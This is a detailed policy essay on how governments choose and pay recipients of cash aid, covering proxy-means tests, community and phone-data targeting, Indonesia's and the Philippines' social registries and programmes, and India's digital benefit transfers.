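The formula does include the loss from giving 19 needy households nothing while 14 others get a lot. Suppose every household in the target group has $500 a year and every other household has $1,500. With ρ = 3, the targeted programme still does about 50 percent more good than the equal payment. The $30 is so small compared with what the families already have that spreading it evenly gains little.

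A basic income saves little by skipping the door-to-door visits, which Hanna and Olken estimate cost 0.8 percent of the payment budget in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Peru. They reached the same conclusion when they set ρ to 1 or 5.

### What the result depends on

The comparison assumes that the budget stays the same however many people get paid. Voters may support a larger budget for a programme that pays them too. In the example with incomes of $500 and $1,500, the budget for equal payments would have to be about 60 percent larger to do as much good as the targeted programme. That would take a lot of extra political support, and Hanna and Olken have no evidence on how much a universal programme would attract.

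Hanna and Olken's simulation also uses each household's consumption on the day of the survey. But families move in and out of poverty, and Indonesia and Peru updated their lists only about every three years. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, cite an estimate that a proxy-means test loses 9 percentage points of accuracy for each year its data are out of date. As a list ages, choosing recipients from it becomes more like choosing them at random, which by Hanna and Olken's formula does less good than splitting the same money equally among everyone. The advantage they found for targeting would therefore shrink in a country that rarely updates its list.

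Any programme that relies on predictions will also treat similar people differently. When the cutoff was in the middle of its range, households with nearly the same consumption got different treatment about 20 percent of the time in Peru and 30 percent in Indonesia. The welfare formula leaves out the resentment this causes, which can be serious. In a 2014 study of an Indonesian cash programme, Cameron and Shah found that crime rose in places where more of the money had gone to households that didn't qualify.

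People can't easily challenge such mistakes, because governments keep the formula secret. If a village official tells a woman she isn't on the list, she can't work out whether she should be. But governments have a good reason to keep the formula secret. In Colombia, once people learned how the scoring worked, suspiciously many households reported traits that put them just below the cutoff.

The government can keep the formula secret and still publish the list of households that qualify. In an Indonesian experiment, it mailed cards to households telling them they qualified for subsidised rice. Villages where it did this received 26 percent more of the rice than villages where only the village head had the list. Telling households that they qualify helps those the formula selected, but not the delivery rider's family, which the formula wrongly rejected.

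A targeted payment can also discourage work, because a family that earns more may lose its place on the list. If an extra $10 a month lowers a family's chance of a $30 payment by 5 percentage points, the family loses $1.50 on average, which acts like a 15 percent tax. A less accurate formula weakens this disincentive for the poor, because their income then has less influence on whether they get paid. The effect seems small so far. Hanna, Olken and other researchers re-examined seven trials of government cash programmes and found no systematic evidence that people worked less.

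### When the money is a windfall

If the money comes from abroad, the government doesn't have to raise anyone's taxes or collect a large sum from the few people who pay income tax. This removes one of Hanna and Olken's main objections to a basic income. But the rich then keep their payments in full unless the government raises their taxes.

The assumption of a fixed budget is more realistic if a foreign donor decides the total. Paying more people won't persuade the donor to send more, so any money that goes to comfortable households leaves less for poor ones. Under a scheme like Yelizarova's global dividend, by contrast, each person has their own claim. If the fund pays a set amount for every resident, leaving someone out frees no money for anyone else, so targeting wouldn't increase payments to the poor.

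The size of the windfall also matters, because a family's first extra dollar does more good than its thousandth. In the earlier example of 100 households with incomes of $500 and $1,500, if the budget grows while the list stays the same, equal payments do more good than the narrow programme once the budget reaches about $100 for every household in the country. The government could respond by widening the list. A programme that reached 80 percent of the target group and a quarter of everyone else would do more good than equal payments until the budget was a little over $300 per household, which is more than half of a poor family's income. The exact amounts depend on the incomes I made up, but it follows from the formula that a larger budget weakens the case for leaving anyone out.

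A proxy-means test is also badly suited to sudden job losses. If a call-centre agent in Manila loses her job to an AI system, she still has her refrigerator and tiled roof, so her score barely changes, and the next household visit may be years away. A programme to compensate people like her would need data on who has lost work. For people on a formal payroll, employers' records would be far more useful than data on household assets.

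Unequal treatment may be harder to defend when the money is a windfall. If the government has told citizens that they all own a share of AI's gains, it fails to pay a family what it owes when it wrongly rejects them. In a program to help the poor, it could call the same rejection an unfortunate mistake.

### Community meetings and phone records

The government can also give each community a fixed number of places and have residents meet to decide who needs them most, instead of relying on roofs and motorbikes. Hanna, Olken and other researchers tested this in an experiment in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods, some of which used a proxy-means test instead. Judged by consumption, the test misclassified about 30 percent of households and the meetings about 33 percent. The meetings were better at finding people who considered themselves poor and were more popular with residents.

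The neighbours seemed to consider what people could earn as well as what they had. They ranked widows as poorer and educated people as richer than their consumption alone would imply. Judging families on their ability to earn may harm work incentives less than an income test would, because families would gain less by working less.

The payment at stake was only about $3, which gave village leaders little reason to cheat. But *Identifying Program Beneficiaries* (Alatas, Olken and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies in Indonesia and Malawi that also found very little favouritism by local elites. It warns that elsewhere the money may go to people with connections to powerful politicians. Village meetings also don't show which villages are poorest, so the government still has to decide how many places each one gets. In another Indonesian study, the neighbours' choices matched long-run poverty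 better than recent losses of income, so neighbours might overlook the call-centre agent too.

Governments can use phone records to choose recipients without visiting them. Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest rural residents during the pandemic, but it had no registry of poor households. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their consumption, matched the answers to their phone records, and trained a machine-learning model to predict consumption from phone use. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how the government expanded its programme to 100 of the country's 397 cantons, or small districts, where people registered with a SIM card and the model scored their past phone use.

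The phone model worked better than choosing people by where they lived, though not by much. The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect knowledge scores 1. According to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), the phone model scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for the geographic methods, and reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent. Alatas and colleagues add that an ordinary proxy-means test would have done better still if Togo had had one ready. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, the 2022 study of the programme by Aiken and others, presents speed as a key advantage but describes the method as "far from perfect".

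Aiken and colleagues later ran the first direct comparison of all three methods, in a poor district of southern Bangladesh. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest 21 percent each method would find. They also used Hanna and Olken's formula to calculate how much good each method would do with a $5 million budget and 100,000 households to screen, after subtracting the cost of screening.

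| Method | Share of the poorest 21 percent found | Extra cost per household screened | Good done, as a share of what perfect information would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-means test | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | About zero | 45.1% |
| Community meetings | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | Not given | 32.6% |

The community meetings did only slightly better than a lottery, which is hard to reconcile with the Indonesian results. Households may have been difficult to tell apart because the area was small and fairly uniformly poor. The organisers also asked for the households with the lowest social and economic status, not the lowest consumption, and participants again favoured widows and widowers. Some of the errors counted in the table may therefore reflect disagreement about who deserves help.

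People in Bangladesh were still 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than to call the phone method fair. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had told them almost nothing about how the phone method worked. In Niger, people were more likely to see a proxy-means test as legitimate than a community meeting, so meetings may not be as popular in other countries as they were in Indonesia.

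Better software seems unlikely to close the gap soon. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that machine learning often improves targeting only modestly. In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the proxy-means test generally didn't make it more accurate. Alatas and colleagues are somewhat hopeful about newer AI methods, but a model can't recover information that isn't in the data on housing, assets and phone use.

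### When screening costs too much

Phone records can still be the best choice when there is little money to hand out. A typical proxy-means test costs about $4 per household screened, while scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. At these costs, Aiken and colleagues found that phone records do more good than the test if the budget is below $15 per household screened, using their accuracy figures from Bangladesh, or below $51, using those from Togo. Of the 95 countries they studied, 66 spend enough on cash assistance for the test to be the better choice under both thresholds, and 10 spend so little that phone records would be better under both.

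Kenya's tax on foreign digital companies raised about a dollar per household last year. A proxy-means test of every household would cost roughly four times as much as the tax raised. Using phone records to identify poor households would leave some money to pay out, but even if only the poorest fifth were paid, they would get only about $5 per household. The government would do better to add the money to a programme that already has a list of recipients.

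Using phone records also puts privacy at risk. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains that they typically include whom a person called, when, for how long and through which cell tower. A government that obtained them to find poor people could also use them to find out whom a journalist had been calling. In Bangladesh, the researchers avoided this by having phone company staff turn the records into statistics, so that neither the researchers nor the government saw any identifiable person's calls. The researchers also asked for consent, which would be much harder in a national programme.

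### Where most people are poor

Indonesia and Peru are middle-income countries where most people are not poor by these programmes' standards. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) examines the same question in 34 countries that are home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. Its method is more flexible than an ordinary proxy-means test because it varies payments according to how poor a household is likely to be. Reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent in each country would cost $211 billion a year in total.

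The targeted payments cost 19 percent as much as paying everyone $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices, which was the extreme poverty line at the time. But most poor people already have part of that amount, so they need less than $2.15. A fairer comparison is with the smallest equal payment to everyone that would reach the same goal in each country, and the targeted payments cost 57 percent as much as that. They also cost four times what a government would need if it could see exactly how much each household consumed. Paying the same amount to everyone who qualifies, as most real programmes do, raises the cost by another 39 percent.

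In some of the poorest countries, the equal payment costs little more than the targeted one, mostly because there are few people to leave out. In the survey from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 84 percent of people were below the poverty line. A government there could skip the formula, the secret weights and the disputes over who is on the list, and lose little. It could still use the survey data to set the size of the payment. Payments of the usual size, about a fifth of what poor people consume, are too small to lift more than a few households out of poverty, however much the government spends in total.

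The poorest states therefore have less need for the information about people's incomes that they lack. A middle-income country such as Indonesia has more to gain from telling rich and poor apart and is also more likely to have the staff to do it.

A country can also mix the two approaches. Alatas and colleagues suggest paying everyone in very poor neighbourhoods and using a proxy-means test elsewhere, though they leave open whether this would reduce errors. In the 34 countries, choosing recipients by region alone, with no household questionnaire, costs 45 percent more than using full survey data, but it is easy to explain and leaves village officials little room to add their relatives. But a family may lose its payment if it moves to a city to find work. Alatas and colleagues cite evidence that India's rural jobs programme discouraged migration for this reason, which would be harmful in a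 country where the better jobs are in the cities.

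## Finding and enrolling recipients in Indonesia and the Philippines

After a government decides which households to pay, it has to find them. Indonesia and the Philippines have each spent close to two decades building a social registry, a database of households used to decide who may receive assistance. Both now regularly pay millions of poor families, whom they found without the help of a strong tax office. Indonesia collects only about 9 percent of GDP in taxes, according to Antara's *Indonesia finalizes preparations for Digital Social Protection launch* (2026).

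### How Indonesia built its list

In October 2005, the Indonesian government roughly doubled the price of fuel, which it had subsidised heavily, and promised poor households 100,000 rupiah (about $10) a month to make up for it. It had no list of poor households, so statistics officers asked neighbourhood leaders who was poor and visited those families with a short questionnaire. Within months the government was paying about 19 million households. Families left off the list protested, sometimes violently. Cameron and Shah linked the programme's badly targeted payments to crime.

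After the payments ended, the government used the 2005 list again to find families for a new conditional cash transfer. The Family Hope Programme, or PKH after its Indonesian name, started in 2007 and pays poor families that keep their children in school and attend health checks. Enumerators returned to every household on the list and asked local officials about any it had missed (Cahyadi, Hanna and colleagues, 2020, *Cumulative Impacts of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs*). The government used the answers to 29 questions in a proxy-means test and aimed to reach roughly the poorest tenth. A family left off the list in 2005 because a neighbourhood leader overlooked or disliked it needed another local official to put it forward in 2007.

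A larger survey in 2011 covered around 25 million households, and several programmes began to share one list. The social affairs ministry later took over the list and relied on local governments to update it, which some did much better than others. By 2022, ministries were using conflicting lists of who was poor. Another survey that year tried to cover the whole population.

In 2025 President Prabowo Subianto ordered them to use one database, the Single National Socioeconomic Data. The statistics office manages it, according to RRI's *Digital Social Protection System Updated to Improve Aid Accuracy* (2026). The database ranks families by welfare in ten groups, called deciles, with the poorest in decile 1. Merging the lists did not correct the errors in them. A 2024 evaluation by the National Economic Council, which advises the president, had found about 40 percent of the data inaccurate,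 according to Antara's *Digital Perlinsos helps gov't target social aid recipients accurately* (2026).

### Listahanan and 4Ps

The Philippines began later and more systematically. From 2009, its welfare department surveyed almost 11 million households and used a formula to class about 5.2 million of them as poor. The resulting registry, Listahanan, supplied the names for the country's conditional cash transfer, the Pantawid Pamilyang Pilipino Program, or 4Ps. The department applied the same formula everywhere, so mayors couldn't simply add their relatives to the list.

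Each Listahanan survey was a huge operation, and the department completed only three. The pandemic delayed the last one. Its results, which arrived in 2022, classed more than a million 4Ps families as no longer poor. The department rechecked these families before removing any and concluded that most were still poor. Some may have bought a refrigerator without earning more, and others had probably lost work since the survey. The government has since been moving to a census that local governments conduct.

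The two conditional programmes have similar rules, but the Philippines spends more on each family. Indonesia also gives a larger group of families a monthly allowance for staple food. The figures in the table come from the 2026 budget plans, with dollar amounts at roughly current exchange rates.

| Programme | Families | Budget | Share of GDP | Payment per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKH (Indonesia) | 10 million | About 29 trillion rupiah | 0.1% | About 2.9 million rupiah ($160) a year on average |
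| Staple food aid (Indonesia) | 18 million | About 44 trillion rupiah | 0.2% | 200,000 rupiah ($11) a month |
| 4Ps (Philippines) | 4.4 million | About 113 billion pesos | 0.4% | Up to about 25,700 pesos ($435) a year on average, since the budget also covers staff |

4Ps pays a family 750 pesos a month for health and 600 for rice, plus 300 to 700 for each of up to three children in school, depending on their level of schooling. A family with one child in primary school and one in junior high school gets about 24,000 pesos a year if it meets all the conditions.

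### What the payments did for children

Indonesia's government randomly chose 438 of 736 sub-districts to receive PKH first, which let researchers measure the programme's effects. It gave priority to new parts of the country when it expanded PKH, so after six years the programme still operated in only 39 percent of the sub-districts it had not initially chosen. The World Bank had surveyed 14,326 households in 360 of the sub-districts before payments began, and Cahyadi and colleagues found 95 percent of these households again in 2013.

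Many families in the chosen sub-districts never received PKH. The share that had ever received it was only 37 percentage points higher there than in the other sub-districts. The researchers therefore attributed the whole difference in outcomes between the two groups to these additional 37 families in every 100. For example, if stunting were 3.3 points lower across the chosen sub-districts, the effect on families that PKH reached would be 3.3 ÷ 0.37, or about 9 points. This calculation assumes that PKH had no effect on recipients' neighbours, which is plausible because only about 6.5 percent of households in a typical village received it.

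Stunting, which means being far too short for one's age, fell among children under five from 39 percent to 30 percent, a 23 percent reduction. Severe stunting fell by more than half, from 18 percent to 8 percent, and the evidence for this effect is stronger after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Neither effect was detectable at the two-year mark. Children probably have to grow up with better food and care before it shows in their height, so a short trial would have missed the programme's most impressive result.

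PKH also raised school enrolment among children aged 7 to 15 by 4 percentage points. About 92.4 percent of comparable children were already enrolled, so the increase cut the share out of school by about half. A midwife or doctor attended almost every birth in PKH families, compared with 77 percent in other families. The share of 13- to 15-year-olds working for wages fell by almost half, from about 9 percent.

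The parents were not noticeably better off. Cahyadi and colleagues found no clear increase in household consumption and could rule out a rise of more than about 10 percent. Families owned no more livestock or land than before. The payments had averaged $970 per household over six years, and their value had fallen from 14 percent of a family's consumption to about 7 percent by the end. Older children stayed in school longer, but those who had reached 18 to 21 were no more likely to have a paid job.

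The government achieved these results with very little enforcement. Families were supposed to lose money if they missed checkups or school, but officials did not start verifying this until at least 2010, and even then often didn't penalise violations. Telling parents what the money was for and having programme staff advise them may have been enough. That is encouraging for a state that can't monitor millions of families, though the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the cash. At the time, PKH reached only the very poor. Now that it pays 10 million families, the average effect may be smaller, because fewer of their children would otherwise be stunted or out of school.

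The Philippines tested 4Ps in a trial of 130 villages, half of which received it first. After about two and a half years, severe stunting among children under three was about 10 percentage points lower in that half. Kandpal and others, cited by Cahyadi and colleagues, suggest that advice to parents about nutrition, particularly dairy, explains part of this. School enrolment rose by about 4.5 percentage points among children aged 6 to 11 but did not clearly change among older children. Families did not consume more overall, and the extra demand raised some local food prices.

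At the time, 4Ps paid only for children up to age 14. The government raised the limit to 18 in 2014. A 2021 evaluation by Orbeta and other Philippine researchers compared families just below the formula's cutoff with families just above it. It found better school attendance and more use of health services, but no improvement in children's nutrition. The stunting result from the first trial is therefore less certain than Indonesia's.

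Philippine state auditors reported in 2022 that about 90 percent of the families in 4Ps were still poor after seven to thirteen years in it. This is weak evidence against the programme, because families that escape poverty are supposed to leave, and those still enrolled will mostly be poor however well it works. The trials are better evidence, and they also give little reason to think that payments of this size lift parents out of poverty.

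### The card that told people what they were owed

Being on the list does little for a household if the local official who hands out the benefit ignores the list. Indonesia's subsidised rice programme entitled poor households to 15 kilograms a month at about a fifth of the market price. Village leaders often shared the rice among everyone, charged more than the official price or let some of it go missing. Eligible households received only about a third of the subsidy they were due.

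The government tested the mailed cards described in the previous section in this programme in 2012, working with Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and other researchers. It sent cards to eligible households in 378 of 572 villages, chosen at random. The 26 percent gain for those households came from both more rice and lower prices, and ineligible households received no less. The researchers estimate that the extra came from a fall of 33 to 58 percent in leakage, here meaning rice that never reached any household.

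Suppose a village is due 100 sacks, of which 30 go to eligible households, 50 go to ineligible households and 20 go missing. If the amount reaching eligible households rises by 26 percent, to about 38 sacks, and ineligible households still get 50, the number that go missing falls by 40 percent, to about 12.

The cards seem to have worked by giving people something to bargain with. A woman who doesn't know that she qualifies, or what the rice should cost, has to accept whatever the village leader tells her, but a card lets her point to the rule. Printing the official price on the cards raised the subsidy by 21 percent. Publicising the list of eligible households in the village raised it by 16 percent compared with only mailing the cards. Each household then knew that its neighbours knew who qualified, which made a complaint more credible.

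The Indonesian government was convinced enough to send cards to 15.5 million households in 2013. Mailing cards costs less than most anti-corruption measures, but it would do little where nobody can hold officials to account.

### Registering by phone in Banyuwangi

Indonesia is now trying to fix the list itself, by letting families apply instead of waiting for an enumerator. The new system is called Digital Perlinsos, from the Indonesian for social protection. The first trial ran in September and October 2025 in Banyuwangi, a regency at the eastern end of Java, according to investortrust.id's *Pemerintah Evaluasi Uji Coba Tahap Pertama Program Bansos Digital*. VOI's *Head of DEN* and Lutfiah M (2026), in *Digitalisasi Perlinsos, Cara Pemerintah Permudah Pendataran-Penyaluran Bansos*, describe most of the process:

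1. The applicant enters her national identity number on a website and shows her face to the camera. The system checks the face against the population register.
2. If she has no digital identity or can't manage the website, a volunteer agent helps her.
3. The system collects records from eight ministries and agencies, including data on her work, electricity connection, vehicles and land.
4. It uses these records and the national database to judge whether the family qualifies.
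5. If she thinks the decision is wrong, she can appeal free of charge. Other residents can also object to a family's place on the list, and they have to bring evidence.

More than 359,000 families registered within three weeks, equivalent to around 60 percent of the regency's population, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia learns from digitalisation of social protection pilot*. A process that used to take 75 to 200 days took minutes or hours. The face check needed no fingerprint or iris scanners, because the register already has facial data on more than 98 percent of the population. Applying used to cost people about 150,000 rupiah and now costs almost nothing, VOI reports.

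The consultancy MSC evaluated the trial for the government committee in charge of the project. It considered the approach feasible but found operational problems that needed attention before the approach was expanded. MSC looked at registration and complaints, which can show whether people managed to apply but not whether more poor families received money.

Making it easy to apply also draws in more people who don't qualify. In an earlier experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, Alatas, Olken and colleagues compared automatic enrolment in PKH with a version in which families had to apply and then pass the same test. The families that got in by applying were substantially poorer than those enrolled automatically, mostly because better-off people didn't bother to apply when they expected rejection. If an application takes two minutes at home, fewer of them will stay away, and data matching will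 have to screen out more applicants. But the experiment doesn't support making applications harder than they were there, since making them slightly harder did not improve the selection further.

Matching records works best for identifying people who own registered property. It can find a shopkeeper who claims to be poor but has two cars and a house in her name. It is much less useful for deciding which of two farm labourers is poorer, because neither may have a car, a land title or a payroll record. It could therefore remove many better-off families from the list and still rank the poorest ones badly.

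The records can also contain errors that hurt poor people. According to Antara, the database placed a central Jakarta resident in decile 5 instead of decile 1 or 2 because it credited them with assets worth a billion rupiah. Some people use a poor neighbour's identity number to register a car or open an account, which makes the neighbour look rich in the database. RRI reports that a pedicab driver in Yogyakarta was in decile 9, among the richest fifth of the country, until a correction moved him to decile 3. The government presents his case as proof that appeals work. It also shows how large the errors can be, and not everyone in his position knows how to appeal.

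Banyuwangi is a fairly easy place to start. Before the trial, Wisnu Setiadi Nugroho, an economist quoted by his university, UGM, warned that the regency has better digital infrastructure than Papua or inland Borneo, and that face checks might exclude some people. GovInsider's *Indonesia’s digital social protection programme as a real DPI test* (2026) cites a figure of only 9.3 percent for internet access in the rural parts of Indonesia's most remote regions, compared with over 35 percent in other rural areas. The government has responded by recruiting more than two million agents, who still handle most registrations. Many applicants therefore still register through a visit from someone in the neighbourhood, as with the 2005 list.

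### The launch that moved from October to December

In September 2026, the government planned to launch the system nationwide in the third week of October, according to CNN Indonesia's *Luhut Kejar Perlinsos Digital Nasional Meluncur Pekan Ketiga Oktober* (2026). By 20 October it had moved the launch to 10 November, as CNN Indonesia's *Perlinsos Digital Bakal Meluncur 10 November, Bansos Ditransfer Tunai* (2026) reported. The government missed that date too, and on 1 December the communications minister was visiting what Lutfiah M still called a trial in North Sumatra. A week later, Antara reported that the launch would take place on 9 December.

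Meanwhile, registration had gone ahead, and Antara put the total at 30 to 31 million families, or about 124 million people, against a target of 48 million families by the end of the year. *Bansos 2027 Mulai Dibuka, Warga Wajib Registrasi di Perlinsos Digital* (Pratiwi, 2026) reports that families must register to be considered for PKH or food aid in 2027, but that registering does not guarantee them either. The first payments based on the new list are due in early 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the list is more accurate than the old one.

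### How bad the old list was

Officials justify the project with figures on how poorly aid is targeted. GovInsider reported that one official, speaking at an event in Jakarta in April, put the exclusion error in Banyuwangi, the share of eligible people whom aid missed, at 77 percent. Bappenas (2025), the national planning ministry, put the average accuracy of the four main assistance programmes at 41.5 percent in 2023, against a target of 57 percent, and said that accuracy had been falling since 2020. The social affairs minister puts mistargeting at more than 45 percent, according to DNABerita's *Diluncurkan Akhir 2026, Perlinsos Digital Catat 30 Juta Pendaftar* (2026).

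These figures don't all measure the same thing, and the 77 percent applies to one regency. Part of an exclusion error also comes from the budget, and matching data can't fix that part. Antara says officials have calculated eligibility for deciles 1 to 4, which contain about 114 million people, or 28 million families of four. PKH has places for 10 million families. Even if every place went to a family in those deciles, the program would miss about 65 percent of the families in them. The true figure would be lower, because some of these families have no children or other members who would qualify them for PKH.

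The 41.5 percent figure is harder to interpret. If it is the share of recipients who belong to the poorest 40 percent, the four programmes did barely better than random selection. If it is the share of the poorest 40 percent who receive aid, it partly reflects how many places the government paid for. The fall since 2020 is worrying either way, and it fits the previous section's finding that lists get worse as they age.

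### Would it save 260 trillion rupiah?

Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, who chairs the National Economic Council and the committee running the project, has said that it could save up to 260 trillion rupiah, or about $15 billion. VOI's *Digitalization of Social Assistance Has the Potential to Save the Budget* describes this as a long-term projection. PKH and the food allowance, the first two programmes to use the system, together cost about 73 trillion rupiah a year, so even abolishing both would save little more than a quarter of the projected amount.

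If the minister's 45 percent is the share of this money that goes to the wrong families, removing all of them would save about 33 trillion rupiah a year, and it would take about eight years to save 260 trillion. The government says it also wants to pay poor families that the old list missed, and whatever it pays them would reduce the saving by the same amount. If the exclusion error is anywhere near 77 percent, there are many such families.

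A saving of 260 trillion rupiah in a single year is possible only if some of it comes from much larger programmes. Indonesia's full social protection budget is around 500 trillion rupiah and includes subsidies for fuel, electricity and fertiliser, much of which goes to people who aren't poor. Luhut seems to have these subsidies in mind. In December he said better data could cut subsidies from around 1,000 trillion rupiah to about 400 trillion, and the government proposes to subsidise people instead of products. An accurate list would make this easier, since the government could compensate poor families when it raised prices. But it would still have to raise prices, and price rises made the 2005 payments necessary.

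In September 2025 the estimated savings were 14 trillion rupiah a year, according to UGM, which is close to what the government would save just by removing the 45 percent of PKH recipients who don't qualify. By August 2026 the estimate was up to 200 trillion, according to RRI's *Digital Integration Speeds Up Social Aid Registration and Checks* (2026). The larger figures evidently cover more programmes, but officials tend to quote them as if they all came from the same reform. The original estimate of 14 trillion is the most believable.

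Luhut also expects the data to raise tax revenue from about 9 percent of GDP to 10 or 11 percent. One percent of GDP is roughly 260 trillion rupiah, so the extra revenue could matter more than any saving on aid. Tax officials would clearly want a database that links people to their land, cars and electricity bills. But people have registered willingly because they hope to receive money. If a street vendor thinks registering will lead to a tax bill, he may stay off the list or put his motorbike in someone else's name.

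### The Philippine payments of 2020

A government that wants to compensate people for a sudden loss of work has to pay them quickly, as the Philippines had to do in the pandemic. In late March 2020, its Congress authorised payments of 5,000 to 8,000 pesos a month for two months to 18 million low-income families, about four times as many as 4Ps covered. These families made up around 70 percent of the population.

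Families already in 4Ps got aid most easily because the welfare department knew who they were and most had cash cards. By mid-April, the department had credited money to about 3.7 million of them.

The registry was of little use for the others. The latest completed Listahanan survey was from 2015 and was designed to find poor families, but many of the people who now needed help were drivers and vendors who had been getting by until the lockdown. Village officials handed out paper forms, local governments drew up lists from them, and people queued for cash during the epidemic. The government extended its deadline from 30 April to 10 May. More than 17 million families eventually received the first payment, which totalled about 100 billion pesos, roughly what 4Ps spends in a year.

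For the second payment, the government relied more on bank accounts and mobile wallets. These digital payments were slower than cash because local governments first had to type up the paper forms, and the department had to look for duplicates and wrong phone numbers. Many families waited until August or September for money meant to cover May.

A call-centre agent in Manila who lost her job to AI would be in the same position as the drivers and vendors, because she has probably never been poor enough for 4Ps. Her advantage over them is that her employer has reported her wages to the social insurance system. In 2020 the government used such records to pay a separate wage subsidy to about three million employees of small businesses.

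### Politicians, suppliers and elections

Village officials handed out the forms in 2020, which gave them considerable power over who got paid. Residents complained that some officials had favoured relatives, split payments between families or taken a cut. The police filed cases against hundreds of people, and in September 2020 the Ombudsman, who prosecutes corrupt officials, suspended 89 village heads for up to six months while investigating. Suspension doesn't establish guilt, and the Philippines has about 42,000 villages, so we can't tell from these cases how common the fraud was.

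In Indonesia's largest known theft from pandemic aid, the social affairs minister, Juliari Batubara, took bribes from the companies that supplied food parcels. The government gave these parcels, worth 300,000 rupiah each, to families in and around Jakarta. In August 2021 a court found that he had received about 32 billion rupiah and sentenced him to 12 years in prison. A perfect registry would have directed the parcels to the right families, but it would not have prevented the bribes. Cash aid leaves less room for this kind of corruption because the government doesn't have to buy goods from suppliers. The government plans to test a switch from goods to direct cash transfers in 2027, according to *Govt to trial direct cash aid transfers in 2027* (Juwita, 2026).

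Indonesia's Supreme Audit Agency also found errors in the lists. It reported that about 6.9 trillion rupiah of the aid paid in 2021 may have gone to people who shouldn't have received it, including some who had died. That is a much smaller share of the total than the minister's 45 percent. Auditors look for payments that break the rules, while household surveys also count families that were listed correctly under the rules but were not poor.

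Aid can also help incumbents without anyone breaking the rules. Mayors had no say in who qualified for 4Ps, but Labonne (2013) found that in competitive races, incumbent mayors' vote share was 26 percentage points higher in municipalities where the programme covered every village than in those where it covered half. Voters apparently credited mayors for aid that the welfare department allocated by formula.

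In Indonesia, the losing candidates in the 2024 presidential election argued that President Joko Widodo had expanded food and cash aid before the vote to help Prabowo, whose running mate was Widodo's son. The Constitutional Court called four ministers to testify and rejected the case by five votes to three. The majority saw no proof that the aid had changed how people voted. The dissenting judges thought the election should be rerun in some areas, partly because of the aid. The dispute was about when the government paid and who took the credit, so an accurate list of recipients would not have settled it.

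Politicians who can't influence a registry may prefer programmes that don't use one. In 2013 the Philippine Supreme Court struck down the "pork barrel", a fund that let individual members of Congress choose projects after the budget had passed. Some of those projects turned out to be fake. For 2025, Congress cut about 50 billion pesos from the 4Ps budget and gave 26 billion to AKAP, a newer programme of one-off payments to low earners. Members of Congress could refer people to AKAP, though the welfare department made the final decision, and critics called it a new pork barrel. In its 2026 budget proposal, the government asked for the 4Ps money again and left out AKAP.

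## Moving the money: India's digital payments

Many of the Philippine families who waited months for their second emergency payment in 2020 were already on a list, but the government had no quick way to send them money. India has worked harder on payments than on lists. In the year to early 2026, its government sent people more than 6.75 trillion rupees, or about 2 percent of GDP, through its direct benefit transfer system, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. India gave up its levies on foreign digital companies, but few countries are better equipped to distribute the money such levies might raise.

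### One payment from the treasury to a village

Suppose a widow in a village in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, is due a pension of 1,000 rupees (about $11) a month. Five things have to work before she has the cash:

1. She needs an Aadhaar number, a 12-digit number that the government issues to residents after recording their fingerprints, irises and face. This step fails if she never enrolled, or if a clerk spelled her name differently in the pension records.
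2. She needs a bank account. Most poor Indians have a basic one that banks opened under a government scheme called Jan Dhan, which began in 2014. The bank may freeze it if she doesn't use it or her paperwork is out of date.
3. Someone has to link the number to the account. A national payments company keeps a directory that matches each Aadhaar number with one bank. If she has two accounts, the money goes to the one she linked most recently, which may not be the one she checks.
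4. The pension department sends a file of names, numbers and amounts, and her bank credits her account. If her entry contains a mistake, the payment bounces, and an official has to notice and send it again.
5. She has to turn the balance into cash. A local shopkeeper who works as the bank's agent scans her finger, a device checks the scan against the Aadhaar database, and he gives her the money. This fails if there is no phone signal, if years of farm work have worn down her fingerprints, or if he has run out of cash. He may also keep some of it.

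If each of the five steps works for 97 percent of people and the failures are unrelated, only 86 percent get their money. An official responsible for one step could truthfully report that it almost always works, even though 14 percent of people go unpaid.

The link is the step recipients are least likely to know about. In 2017 it emerged that the phone company Airtel had opened accounts at its own bank for customers who thought they were only verifying their SIM cards. Because subsidies go to the most recently linked account, cooking-gas subsidies for more than two million people went to these new accounts. Many recipients thought the government had stopped paying.

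Bank accounts are common in India, but many are idle. In 2025 the government told parliament that owners had not used about 130 million of the 560 million Jan Dhan accounts for two years.

### Identity, payment and entitlement

To pay a widow's pension, the government has to establish who she is, decide whether she is entitled to it, and move the money to her account. People who praise or criticise India's system often treat these three tasks as one. An Aadhaar number helps establish her identity and makes it hard for her to claim twice under different names, but it contains no information about her income or whether her husband is alive.

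India is best at moving money. One of its largest cash programmes, PM-KISAN, pays 6,000 rupees a year, in three instalments, to families that own farmland. It has paid out more than 4 trillion rupees, according to The Pioneer's *Digital India plugged welfare leakages* (2026). People who pay income tax aren't eligible, but official data released in 2021 showed that payments had gone to about two million ineligible people, more than half of them taxpayers. These people were only about 2 percent of recipients. Their payments reached the right accounts, but the account holders shouldn't have been on the list. The government could find the taxpayers because they had filed returns, but it has no similar way to find a prosperous trader who files nothing.

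The state of Maharashtra made bigger mistakes. In 2024, a few months before an election, it began paying 1,500 rupees a month to women in poorer families. About 25 million people enrolled. A year later it suspended payments to about 2.6 million of them and found more than 14,000 men among the recipients. A Hindi article in Business Standard, *DBT योजनाओं का दूसरा पहलू!* (Varshney, 2026), reports that studies find such payments to women have benefits, but that mass removals have started an argument about who is eligible and how states decide. A fast payment system lets a government enrol people before an election and check their eligibility afterwards.

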